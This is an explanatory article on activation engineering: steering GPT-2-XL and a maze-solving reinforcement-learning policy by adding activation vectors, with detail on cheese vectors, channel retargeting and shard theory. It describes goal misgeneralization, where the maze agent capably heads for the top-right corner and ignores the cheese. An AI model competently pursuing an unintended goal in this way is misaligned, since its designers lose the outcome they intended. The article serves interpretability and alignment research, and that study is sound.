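# Steering GPT-2-XL and a Maze-Solving Network by Adding Activation Vectors

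## What are activations, and which two networks were steered?

Activation engineering is a way of changing what a trained neural network does by changing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. A small group around Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend), coined the name and in 2023 published two demonstrations as forum posts. One steered a network that moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese, making the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time. The other steered GPT-2-XL, a language model from OpenAI, making it write about weddings or continue "I hate you because" with a compliment.

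The researchers steered both networks in much the same way. They ran the network on two inputs that differed mainly in one respect, such as a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, and subtracted the network's internal numbers for one input from those for the other. Then they added the result to the network's internal numbers, or subtracted it from them, while the network processed further inputs. A list of numbers used this way is called a steering vector.

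### Weights and activations

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights or parameters, sums the products, usually applies a simple function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results are called activations, and they depend on the input. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass.

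For example, a unit might compute 2a − b and replace any negative result with zero. With inputs a = 3 and b = 1, its activation is 5; with a = 2 and b = 1, it is 3. If someone changes the weight 2 to 3, the two activations become 8 and 5, and the unit produces these new values until someone changes the weight back. If someone instead leaves the weight at 2 and adds 4 to the activation during the first run, the later layers receive 9 instead of 5, and the next run is back to normal unless the person adds the 4 again.

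Fine-tuning, the usual way to change a model's behaviour, adjusts the model's weights. It needs example data and backward passes, which calculate how each weight should change to improve the output. A steering vector made by subtracting activations needs only forward passes. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), the paper that grew out of the GPT-2-XL post, sorts earlier methods by whether they change the weights, the prompt, the choice of output words or, like its own method, the activations.

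The line between weights and activations is a little blurred mathematically. Many layers contain a bias, a constant that the layer adds whatever the input, and adding one fixed vector at one layer on every run amounts to changing such a constant. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) make this point about their own intervention in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In practice, steering differs from changing weights in how people find the vector and how easily they can scale or remove it. Steering a model this way also requires access to its internals, which a company that sells only the model's text output does not normally give.

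### How GPT-2-XL turns text into a prediction

GPT-2-XL is the largest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers. It was not trained as a chat assistant and only assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often with the space before it. In the experimental setup, "I love dogs" became four tokens because the software added a start-of-text marker before the three words.

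The model is a transformer, a design that keeps a separate running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, and in GPT-2-XL it has 1,600 numbers, so that "I love dogs" produces 6,400 of them at each layer. It begins as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for the token and its position. Every layer then reads the stream and adds something to it:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

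Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary network) processes each position separately. Layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, so a vector inserted before layer 6 is still part of the sum that layer 7 and later layers receive, although later layers may add terms that partly cancel it. Attention also carries the vector's effects to later positions, including those without an inserted vector.

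Before each attention and MLP step, and again at the end, the model applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the residual stream vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. For example, (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1). In GPT-2-XL, the result always has a length of about 40, the square root of its number of entries (1,600), before some learned rescaling. The overall size of the residual stream therefore matters much less than the relative sizes of the vectors that make it up. If a steering vector is ten times as long as the existing residual stream vector, LayerNorm shrinks their sum to the usual length, and the next step receives mostly steering vector.

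After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. It converts each score z to a probability by dividing e to the power z by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a completion of fifty tokens takes fifty predictions.

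### Perplexity and KL divergence

Reading steered completions shows whether they are about weddings, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model has become worse at everything else. The researchers used two standard measures to check that.

Perplexity tells how well a model predicts a given text. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the logarithms of these probabilities, change the sign, and raise e to the result:

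perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose a text has two tokens to predict, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. Their product is 1/16, the geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a model that gives four tokens equal probability at each step. If a steered model gives both tokens 0.5, its perplexity is 2. The perplexity ratio, steered divided by unsteered, is then 0.5. A ratio below 1 means steering made the text more likely. A working wedding vector should lower the ratio below 1 on sentences about weddings and leave it near 1 on other sentences.

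KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) needs no text to score. It compares two whole probability distributions, for instance the unsteered model's next-token probabilities P and the steered model's probabilities Q at the same point in a prompt:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Suppose only two continuations are possible, "party" and "wedding". The unsteered model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the steered model gives "party" 0.25 and "wedding" 0.75. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.75), or about 0.144. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The order matters, since swapping P and Q gives about 0.131. KL divergence measures how much steering has changed the predictions, not whether the change was good, so a vector that produces gibberish can score as high as one that makes the model write about weddings.

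### The maze agent and its training

The maze network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. Turner's group used a network that Langosco, Koch and colleagues had already trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which they set out to produce agents that competently pursue the wrong goal.

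The maze network is a policy, which means it turns an observation into a probability for each available action. The observation is a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the whole maze, and the actions are moving in one of four directions or standing still. The network has no memory, so each move depends only on the current image. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, according to both the original forum post and the paper by Mini and colleagues.

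A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across an image and computes one number at each place. The numbers from one such grid form a channel, a kind of coarse picture in which a high value in the upper left comes from something in the upper left of the maze. The layer where the group intervened is about halfway through the network and has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations in all. A researcher can view a channel as a picture and compare it with the maze to look for what it tracks, but the 1,600 numbers in a GPT-2-XL residual stream have no spatial order.

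Langosco and colleagues built their mazes by modifying Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels at random. The original maze game puts the cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues first fixed it in the top-right corner, then also trained agents with the cheese somewhere in a larger region around that corner. Mini and colleagues describe fifteen such networks, one for each region from 1 × 1 up to 15 × 15 squares, and mainly study the one trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5 × 5. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 mazes, ranging from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares. The mazes contain no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares.

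In such training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" lead along nearly the same route. They differ slightly because the cheese can be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region, so a mouse that stopped at the corner square would miss cheese a few squares away. The trained network must therefore respond to the cheese at least at close range. When Ulisse Mini, a member of Turner's group, trained a fresh copy, its reward levelled off at the maximum, so too little training does not explain the network's later behaviour. But no training maze put the cheese far from the corner, so the rewards could not determine which goal the network should follow when the two conflicted.

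At test time the cheese may be anywhere, so reaching it can require a different route from heading to the top right. The agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese fixed in the corner ignored the cheese and walked to the corner. The 5 × 5 network is less consistent. It goes to the cheese in some mazes, towards the top right in others, and in a few it ends up at neither. Langosco and colleagues report that widening the region where the cheese was placed in training helped, though the agents kept using location as a stand-in for cheese until the region was quite large.

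This is goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues define it as what happens when an agent trained on one reward, the intended objective, earns little of that reward in conditions unlike its training because it acts capably in a way that fits a different reward, the behavioural objective. An agent that gets stuck against a wall has instead failed in capability. To separate the two cases formally, they compare two explanations of an agent's path. One treats the agent as pursuing some goal and averages the probability of the path over many possible goals. The other treats it as a device with fixed responses to what is in front of it, and averages over many such devices. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and the goal-seeking explanation makes the observed paths more probable.

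They could do this calculation in a small grid world. For paths that led reliably to the wrong place, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the goal-seeking explanation and 30 under the device explanation, where a lower number means a more probable path. For the paths of an agent that got lost whenever its starting point moved, the figures were 72 and 69 respectively. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The claim that the maze agent has a "top-right goal" is therefore based on watching where it goes, and the same authors acknowledge that other goals might fit the behaviour equally well. Evidence from inside the network could narrow the possibilities, which was one reason Turner's group looked there.

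### The order of publication

The maze work came first. The forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* contains notes dated 4 and 9 March 2023, so it appeared on 9 March at the earliest. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network*, by TurnTrout (2023), Turner's forum name, lists it with three companion posts under the date 20 April 2023. The GPT-2-XL post followed and refers back to the maze results. The preprint of *Activation Addition* came out in August 2023. In a later, expanded version titled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, most of the new experiments used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Mini and colleagues submitted the maze paper on 12 October 2023, about seven months after the forum post reported its main findings. The paper applying the method to Llama 2, Meta's family of language models, came last.

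## How does a cheese vector change where the maze agent goes?

Without steering, the maze network trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares usually finds the cheese even when it is elsewhere. Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes to see when it finds the cheese. They discarded mazes with the cheese inside the training region, and mazes where the cheese was on the way to the top-right corner, since the mouse doesn't have to choose between the two there. The remaining 5,239 mazes each have a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

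The mazes pictured in the forum post give a less favourable impression. Mini and colleagues chose them to show the mouse heading competently for the corner as well as the cheese, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the selection is biased. In one maze, the mouse is three squares from the cheese but still heads for the corner. In maze 0 (the game generates each maze from a number), the mouse often heads for neither and settles on the right-hand side, well below the corner.

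### What predicts the choice

Mini and colleagues measured the distances between several landmarks in each maze, in a straight line and in steps along the maze's paths. They then used logistic regression to predict from these distances whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The regression multiplies each distance by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A penalty on large coefficients pushed the coefficients of distances that didn't help the prediction towards zero. The researchers fitted the regression on 80% of the mazes, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this for ten random splits.

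They based their main result on three distances. All three have negative coefficients, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of them is larger. Leaving out one at a time shows how much each adds to the prediction:

| Distances used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "reaches the cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to top-right square | 75.9% |
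| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The regression still mispredicts the mouse's behavior in more than one maze in six. Some errors are unavoidable because the mouse picks its moves at random according to the network's probabilities, so it may behave differently on a second run.

The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. In one pictured maze the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the top right, but in another it doesn't detour two squares for cheese farther from the corner. A commenter on the forum post found this surprising, since a convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere in the image. One of the researchers replied with a map of 10,000 runs in which the chance of reaching the cheese clearly varied with its position relative to the corner, but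 added that the relationship was not linear and that the map was not direct evidence of causation.

Reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards, so if an agent had simply learned to maximise its reward, its choice at the decision square should depend on the number of steps to the cheese and not on the straight-line distance through the walls. Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing whether straight-line distance matters even after controlling for the number of steps. Mini and colleagues found that it does, and concluded that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it.

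This finding is weaker than it sounds because the two distances have a correlation of 0.886. Either can largely replace the other in a regression, and leaving one out lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. When features are this correlated, a regression can also split the weight between them almost arbitrarily, and may give one of them the wrong sign if another's coefficient compensates.

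A commenter raised this problem when the forum post came out. The post's first analysis used four distances and predicted 83.3% of outcomes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "cheese". According to one odd coefficient, the mouse seemed more likely to choose the cheese the farther the decision square was from the top-right 5 × 5 region. The commenter warned that when features are correlated, even the sign of a coefficient may be misleading. The group agreed that the odd coefficient was an artefact but defended the other three. They had computed variance inflation factors, which measure how much correlation among the features increases the uncertainty of each coefficient. The values for the two distances to the cheese were 4.64 and 4.66, a little above the usual warning level of 4, but both coefficients kept their signs when the group repeated the regression on 200 random subsets of the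 features.

The same reply reports a second set of 10,000 runs, in which the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese did not help in some of the regressions. The group did not know why. Evidence from the other trained networks is also mixed. Mini and colleagues fitted the three-distance regression to thirteen networks, trained with the cheese in regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for steps to the cheese and for distance from cheese to corner were negative in all thirteen. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The network probably does respond to visual closeness, and the researchers are about as cautious in their appendix, but the effect of path distance is much better supported.

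### How to read the arrow plots

The agent moves partly at random, so studying it by watching single runs is slow. Mini proposed showing its whole policy for a maze in one picture. The researchers place the mouse on each open square, run the network once, and draw an arrow there. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus the probability of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus the probability of moving down.

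Suppose the network gives "right" a probability of 0.7, "left" 0.1, "up" 0.03, "down" 0.07 and "stand still" 0.1. The arrow is then (0.6, −0.04), which points almost directly right. Following the arrows from the bottom left traces the mouse's most likely route. The network has no memory, so the arrow on a square doesn't depend on how the mouse got there.

A short arrow is ambiguous, since moving left and right with equal probability produces the same zero-length arrow as standing still. But the plots make it easy to compare the network before and after an intervention. The researchers plot the original arrows, the new arrows, and the difference between them. If an intervention affects only the mouse's response to the cheese, the difference plot should be nearly blank except where the original arrows led to the cheese.

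### Making the cheese vector

The network consists mainly of three large blocks, each with several convolutional layers. Within a block are two smaller residual blocks, which add their output to their own input, much as a transformer's layers do. To make and use a cheese vector, the group did the following:

1. They took two images of the same maze with the mouse on its starting square, one with the cheese and one without.
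2. They ran the network on both images and recorded the activations after the first residual block of the second large block. Each recording is a 128 × 16 × 16 array.
3. They subtracted the recording without cheese from the recording with cheese, number by number. The result is the cheese vector for that maze.
4. For any other position of the mouse, they ran the network on the current image up to the same layer, added the cheese vector multiplied by a coefficient α, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation.

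Writing A for the activations at this layer, the intervention is:

A′ = A(cheese, mouse's current square) + α × [A(cheese, starting square) − A(no cheese, starting square)]

Subtracting the cheese vector means setting α to −1. Turner tried subtracting the vector at every available layer and chose the one where the result looked interesting. Mini and colleagues also tried other values of α and found no appreciable difference.

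When the mouse is at the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector from the activations with cheese gives exactly the activations without cheese, so the network must behave as if the cheese were gone. After the mouse moves, the match may only be approximate. Suppose one activation is 5 with cheese and 2 without it at the start, so the vector's entry is 3. If the same activation is 6 with cheese and 2.5 without it when the mouse is halfway through the maze, subtracting 3 leaves 3, which is close to 2.5 but not equal to it. In general, the steered activations equal those without cheese plus an error, which is the amount by which the cheese's effect on the activations has changed since the start.

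At this layer the error can be small or zero. A convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring places, and Mini and colleagues calculate that by this point cheese in the corner of the image can affect only 25 of the 256 activations in a channel, while cheese in the middle can affect 100. If the mouse affects none of the same activations, either at the start or at its current square, the cheese's effect stays the same and the subtraction removes it completely. One commenter noted that subtracting at the input layer would erase the cheese from the picture, and that roughly the same should happen at later layers as long as the network is mainly decoding the image. The commenter suggested that the layer where the subtraction stops working might be where the network starts to plan its moves.

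### What happens when the vector is subtracted or added

Mini and colleagues measured the effect using the network's action probabilities at the decision squares of mazes 0 to 99. According to the original forum post, subtracting each maze's own cheese vector reduced the median probability of a step towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of a step towards the top right rose substantially, while the probability of other actions, such as turning back or standing still, hardly changed. The probability of going for the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

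These figures are the strongest evidence for the cheese vector, but they measure a single step at a single square, not how many complete runs end at the cheese. The arrow plots suggest that the change usually affects the mouse's whole route. In maze 54, for instance, the original arrows lead to the cheese, while the steered arrows pass it and continue to the right.

Any large enough disturbance might stop the mouse from finding the cheese, so the group also added random numbers of about the same size as the cheese vector's entries to the same layer. The arrows became short and disordered, which means the network no longer steered the mouse coherently anywhere. The group published this control for only one maze, but the measurements at the decision squares are further evidence that the cheese vector does more than disrupt the network, since random damage should not have moved so much of the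 probability to the path towards the corner.

Adding the cheese vector instead, with α = +1, had no clear effect at the decision squares of the hundred mazes. This surprised the researchers, who had first thought of the vector as a general desire for cheese that they could turn up or down. Peli Grietzer, a member of the group, proposed that the vector carries information that cheese is at a particular place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese from the network, while adding it would only mark cheese where the network already detects some.

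If Grietzer is right, a cheese vector from one maze should work in another only when the cheese is in the same place. The group's examples fit this prediction. The vector from maze 0 made the mouse ignore the cheese in maze 795, which has different walls but cheese in the same position. The same vector did nothing in maze 3. Mini and colleagues report that vectors often transferred when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, but they don't give a success rate.

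Mini and colleagues also compared the steered network with the original network in the same maze without any cheese. If subtracting the vector only hid the cheese, the two networks should behave identically. The networks did so in mazes 0 and 12, but not in maze 7. Maze 7 is only 5 × 5 squares, so the mouse is always close to the cheese, and the cheese's effect on the activations may change more as the mouse moves. A few selected plots aren't enough to tell whether this explains the difference. They describe hiding the cheese as an important approximation to what the vector does, but not a complete account.

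### The same recipe in other networks

Turner tested the method on the other fourteen maze networks because the 5 × 5 network might have been a lucky choice. He had avoided looking at their results beforehand, and predicted with 80% confidence that subtracting a cheese vector would visibly work in at least seven of them, meaning that noticeably fewer arrows would point toward the cheese in mazes where the mouse normally goes to it.

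The method worked in nearly all of the networks. The network trained with the cheese always in the corner square never goes out of its way for cheese, so it had no cheese-seeking to remove, and the 2 × 2 network does so too rarely to show clearly whether the method worked. The result was less clean in the 14 × 14 network, whose mouse normally heads for the cheese from across the maze. After the subtraction, the mouse weakly avoided the cheese, so Turner suspected that a smaller coefficient might suit this network better. He judged the results by eye and illustrated them with one maze per network. He also computed a new vector for each network, so the procedure transferred between networks, rather than any particular vector.

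The 6 × 6 network complicates Grietzer's explanation, because adding the cheese vector in maze 0 did draw the mouse more strongly to the cheese. Subtracting the vector had almost the same effect as in the 5 × 5 network. Perhaps the 6 × 6 network normally registers the cheese less fully, so adding the vector can still strengthen the signal, but Turner reports the difference without explaining it.

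### The top-right vector

Turner looked for another vector after a colleague objected that if the idea were sound, the maze agent should have more than one. He had failed to find others in January 2023. This time he started from Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more strongly attracted to the top right when the maze has an open path all the way into the corner. His first idea worked, though he had given it a 30% chance.

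The top-right vector again comes from two images with the mouse on its starting square. One shows the original maze, and the other adds a corridor leading to the extreme top-right corner. The cheese is in the same place in both. Turner recorded the activations at the same layer as before and subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the maze with the corridor. The paper's main text reverses this subtraction, but its appendix agrees with Turner. In his experience, the corridor has to connect to the rest of the maze, and an isolated open square in the corner does not produce a useful vector.

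When Turner added this vector in maze 0, the mouse went all the way up to the corner instead of settling below it. It did the same in maze 2. In the hundred mazes, Mini and colleagues found that adding the vector made the mouse more likely to step towards the top right at the decision square, but they plot the increase without stating its size. The vector usually had less effect in smaller mazes, and it had none in maze 1, which is only 3 × 3 squares.

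Turner tried different coefficients only in individual mazes. In maze 0, a coefficient of 0.5 had a minor effect and 1 had a strong one. Raising it to 5 or 10 had little further effect. At 20 the policy broke down, and the mouse became much more likely to move down or left wherever it stood.

Subtracting the top-right vector had no effect on the mouse's tendency to go to the corner, either in Turner's plots or at the decision squares of the hundred mazes. The cheese vector shows the reverse pattern, working when subtracted but doing little when added. Mini and colleagues hypothesized that the network tracks a "priority" for reaching the corner and that adding the top-right vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector should lower the priority, so the result counts against their hypothesis. Turner wrote that he wished he knew why subtracting the vector had no effect.

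Grietzer's account of the cheese vector suggests one explanation for both cases. The top-right vector may encode an open corridor at a certain place in the image. Adding it would then make the network respond to a corridor that isn't there. Subtracting it would remove a corridor that the maze never had, just as adding the cheese vector marks cheese that the network has already detected.

Some of Turner's transfer tests fit this reading. The vector from maze 0 drew the mouse to the top-right corner in maze 2. In maze 28, it tended to send the mouse up and then right, but the mouse did not quite reach the corner. When he added a vector from the tiny maze 1 to the much larger maze 60, the mouse went to the middle of the maze. The game surrounds small mazes with walls to fill the 25 × 25 grid, so the top-right corner of a 3 × 3 maze is near the middle of the image. If the vector had just steered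 the mouse toward the top right, the mouse should have gone to the corner of the larger maze. But these are three hand-picked pairs of mazes, and nobody in the group tested the corridor explanation directly.

### Using both vectors at once

The group also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same forward pass, at the same layer. In the maze that Mini and colleagues show, the mouse then ignored the cheese and went to the extreme top-right corner. Turner describes the two vectors' effects as roughly additive, although the group had expected the vectors to interfere with each other because the network had never been trained with anything added to its activations.

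Combining the two vectors is a fairly easy test, however. At a decision square, both changes favour going away from the cheese and towards the corner. Elsewhere they mostly affect different parts of the maze, since the cheese vector matters where the mouse would have gone to the cheese and the top-right vector has most of its effect in the upper right. A harder test would have used two vectors that each pull the mouse towards a different place. These two could not be used that way, because adding the cheese vector did not attract the 5 × 5 network's mouse to the cheese. The paper's heading for the result makes the suitably modest claim that the two vectors "sometimes do not destructively interfere".

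## Which parts of the maze network track the cheese, and do they encode a goal?

The cheese vector covers a whole layer, so its success doesn't show which of its numbers change the mouse's route. To find out, Grietzer looked through the channels that the vector altered in the layer where Turner had subtracted it, and noticed channel 55, which had positive numbers around the cheese and negative numbers elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese left, the positive patch moved left too.

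Grietzer then set channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. The mouse became slightly but reliably less likely to go for the cheese, and he noticed no other change. He and Turner then inspected all 128 channels of the layer and found ten more that visibly track the cheese. These eleven are the cheese channels. Because they picked the channels by eye, they could have missed one that encodes the cheese's position less visibly. The channels also give only the cheese's approximate position. The game grid is 25 squares wide and a channel is 16 numbers wide, so each activation covers about one and a half squares in each direction.

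### Swapping in activations from another maze

A channel that tracks the cheese may also carry other information, such as about nearby walls, and later layers may use it. Mini and colleagues tested this with resampling, a technique from a 2022 method called causal scrubbing. If the cheese channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, then replacing their activations with those from any other maze with cheese at the same coordinates should not change the network's behavior.

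The researchers ran the network on one maze up to the chosen layer, overwrote the eleven cheese channels with their values from a second maze, and then ran the remaining layers. The other 117 channels kept their values from the first maze. The second maze had different walls, and its cheese was either at the same coordinates as in the first maze or somewhere else.

The researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a second maze, at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The swap changed the network's most probable action in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was at the same coordinates. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little information about something other than the cheese's position. The 40% is harder to interpret, because even a perfect swap needn't change the action. The new cheese position may call for the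 same move, and the mouse often ignores cheese that is far from the top-right corner. In most of the paper's examples with activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse headed for the top right.

A second measurement is less favourable. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes, and repeated the swap with eleven randomly chosen other channels as a control:

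| Channels overwritten | Second maze has cheese at the same place | Second maze has cheese at a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position matters only for the cheese channels, as the hypothesis predicts. But if these channels carried only that position, the 0.88% figure should be close to zero, and it is higher than the figure for the control channels. Turner found the result weaker than he expected. Mini and colleagues suggested in the forum post that they had probably picked channels with an unusually large influence on the network's actions, so disturbing them in any way has a larger effect. They also pointed out that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones. A commenter proposed addressing this second problem by weighting each square by how often the mouse would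 visit it. The decision-square figures already partly address it, and they are better evidence that the channels influence behaviour mainly through the cheese's position.

### Sending the mouse to a chosen square

Turner guessed that if he moved the positive numbers in channel 55, the mouse would follow them. The researchers picked a target in the maze, set the matching activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and let the network finish its forward pass. They had tuned this value by hand on maze 0, and it is about nine times the value of around 0.6 that real cheese normally produces there. The mouse often went to the target and ignored the real cheese, although the researchers had changed only one of the 32,768 activations.

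The channel's negative values seem to matter little. The researchers set the whole channel to −0.2, a typical negative value, except for a high positive value at the target. The mouse followed the target about as well as before and was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, probably because this erased the cheese's positive patch.

The group calls this retargeting, and it doesn't work everywhere. In maze 0 it was reliable in the top half and less so in the bottom half. The group also posted results for three randomly generated mazes, without picking them for good results, and retargeting was hard in one of them. When a reader asked for success rates in the largest mazes, one of the researchers guessed that retargeting with around eleven activations would have a success rate of about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but had not measured either rate.

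The later paper did measure retargeting, though not as the share of runs in which the mouse arrives. Mini and colleagues take the shortest path to a target and compute the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gives to the steps along it:

path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a path has three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their product is 0.243 and the path probability is about 0.62. This measure lets the researchers compare near and distant targets, but it makes retargeting look more reliable than it is. On a ten-step path with a path probability of 0.695, the mouse takes all ten steps without a detour about 2.6% of the time.

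The researchers removed the cheese from the first 100 mazes and made every open square a target in turn. They compared several edits:

- **Channel 55 alone, set to +5.5.** On 13 × 13 mazes, the average path probability was 0.647.
- **Seven "effective" channels, each set to +2.3.** Averages for this subset of the cheese channels lay between those for the other two edits, but the paper plots them without stating figures.
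- **All eleven cheese channels, each set to +1.0.** The average on 13 × 13 mazes was 0.695.

Small edits spread over many channels therefore work slightly better than one large edit. All three become less effective as mazes get bigger.

The target's distance from the top-right path, which runs from the mouse's starting square to the top-right corner, affects retargeting much more than the choice of channels does. With the effective channels, the path probability is about 0.9 for targets on that path but falls below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away. The unedited network is also less likely to go to distant squares, so the researchers divided the edited network's path probability by the unedited one's. The ratio peaks at about 5 for targets near the path and declines with distance, but stays above 1. Retargeting therefore helps at every distance, but if the original probability is tiny, even a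 fivefold increase leaves it small.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network must have other cheese-tracking mechanisms besides the eleven channels. They may well be right, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Real cheese produces a pattern of values across neighbouring activations, while the edits put one large number in each channel. Even if the eleven channels carried all the network's information about the cheese, the later layers might respond less well to the edits. Copying the channels' values from the same maze with cheese on the target square would have been a fairer test.

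### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

The group described channel 55 as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter on the forum post asked why it wasn't just the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, but it need not change the agent's desire for cheese.

Mini and colleagues gave two replies. In one, Grietzer pointed to differences between the channels. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Mini had also found signs that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. Grietzer therefore thought each channel gates a slightly different computation that makes the mouse pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

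Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the network's calculation draws the mouse to a target that tracks the cheese. By this definition, changing the agent's estimate of the cheese's location counts as changing the motivation. He added that any motivation must consist of operations that don't look like motivation on their own, so people will feel that something is missing when they first see one broken down into its parts.

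The commenter accepted that motivations reduce to simple operations, but thought the distinction mattered for control. In a maze, changing a belief about the cheese's position has a predictable effect. In a more capable agent with complicated plans, it would be hard to work out which false belief would make it, for example, put the red balls in the blue basket. Changing the agent's values, if they exist as a separate part of it, might do this reliably. Turner agreed that retargeting was not a practical way to control a very capable AI, and said he was more interested in how training forms motivations.

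The experiments fit the commenter's reading at least as well as the group's. Overwriting a belief about the cheese's position would also send the mouse to a new target, and Grietzer himself had explained the cheese vector as hiding the cheese from the network. His point about channels 42 and 55 shows that the network uses its information about the cheese in several ways, but the channels could contain only that information. To find a motivation in the commenter's sense, the group would have needed to change whether the mouse pursued the cheese without changing the network's information about it. The paper's phrase "goal representations" is accurate if it means representations of the goal object's location.

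### Shard theory and the predictions made beforehand

Turner's group chose its experiments with shard theory in mind. According to this theory, reinforcement learning usually gives an agent many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, rather than one fixed objective. Each shard is strongest in situations like those in which the agent earned rewards. Shards consist of smaller circuits, or subshards, which researchers should be able to manipulate separately.

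The group made some predictions in advance, but they were not a clean test of the theory. Before the project, Turner proposed checking whether straight-line distance to the cheese matters. It probably does, but the evidence is weak. The group also published a questionnaire before releasing its results, but the researchers already knew some of the answers. They later said they had included extra questions so that readers couldn't tell what they had found. Turner recorded no prediction about channel 55 before he tried to move the mouse with it.

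The readers' answers show how surprising the results were to outsiders. One reader put 60% on the agent having several goals that depend on context, 10% on it planning towards a single objective, and 30% on it doing something stranger than either. The same reader put only 10% on the group being able to easily send the mouse to a range of places by editing at most 0.01% of the activations. Editing channel 55 changes about 0.003% of the activations in its layer, although it can't send the mouse everywhere.

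The prediction of several context-dependent goals was fairly accurate. The mouse's choice varies with the cheese's position, and the cheese channels can be edited separately, with different effects. But the group had initially expected only two goals, the cheese and the top-right corner, and had dismissed as exceptions the mazes where the mouse went to neither. They corrected this only late in the project.

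In a comment under the post, a defender of shard theory went further, arguing that if training selected above all for policies that maximise reward, it should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese, because going to the corner often earns nothing even when the cheese is in the 5 × 5 region. Another commenter doubted that anyone held the view being criticised. The argument also omits that the trained network reached the cheese almost every time in its training mazes, so its failures elsewhere did not reduce its reward. The result still counts against describing the network by a single simple goal, such as "get the cheese" or "go to the corner".

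The forum post also proposed the algebraic value-editing conjecture, a much broader hypothesis that simple additions and subtractions of activations can "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" without retraining. The post's example is a "niceness vector", made by subtracting a model's activations on prompts that lead to unkind completions from its activations on prompts that lead to kind ones.

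Turner recorded probabilities for several versions of this conjecture. In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, he gave a 60% chance that the method could quickly remove or change a language model's values. By 4 March he had lowered this to 35% because other vectors had failed in the maze agent. Five days later he raised it to 65% after getting further results and learning of related research. According to the post, the cheese vector may work only because one obvious feature drives the agent's behaviour. In 2024 Turner judged that the conjecture seemed true and called it his most successful prediction. That judgement depends partly on how large a change counts as deep, which the post doesn't specify.

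### Where the wrong direction appears

The cheese channels are in the middle of the network. In July 2023, a researcher outside Turner's group studied the last convolutional layer to find out why the mouse sometimes heads for the corner instead of the cheese.

The researcher made two mazes that differed by a single wall. In one, the route to the cheese began with a step up, and in the other with a step to the right. They compared the network's activations for the two mazes and found that channel 121 of the last convolutional layer had a high total activation when the route to the cheese led up. The same pattern held in random mazes with the cheese in the training region. Channel 73 behaved the same way for steps to the right.

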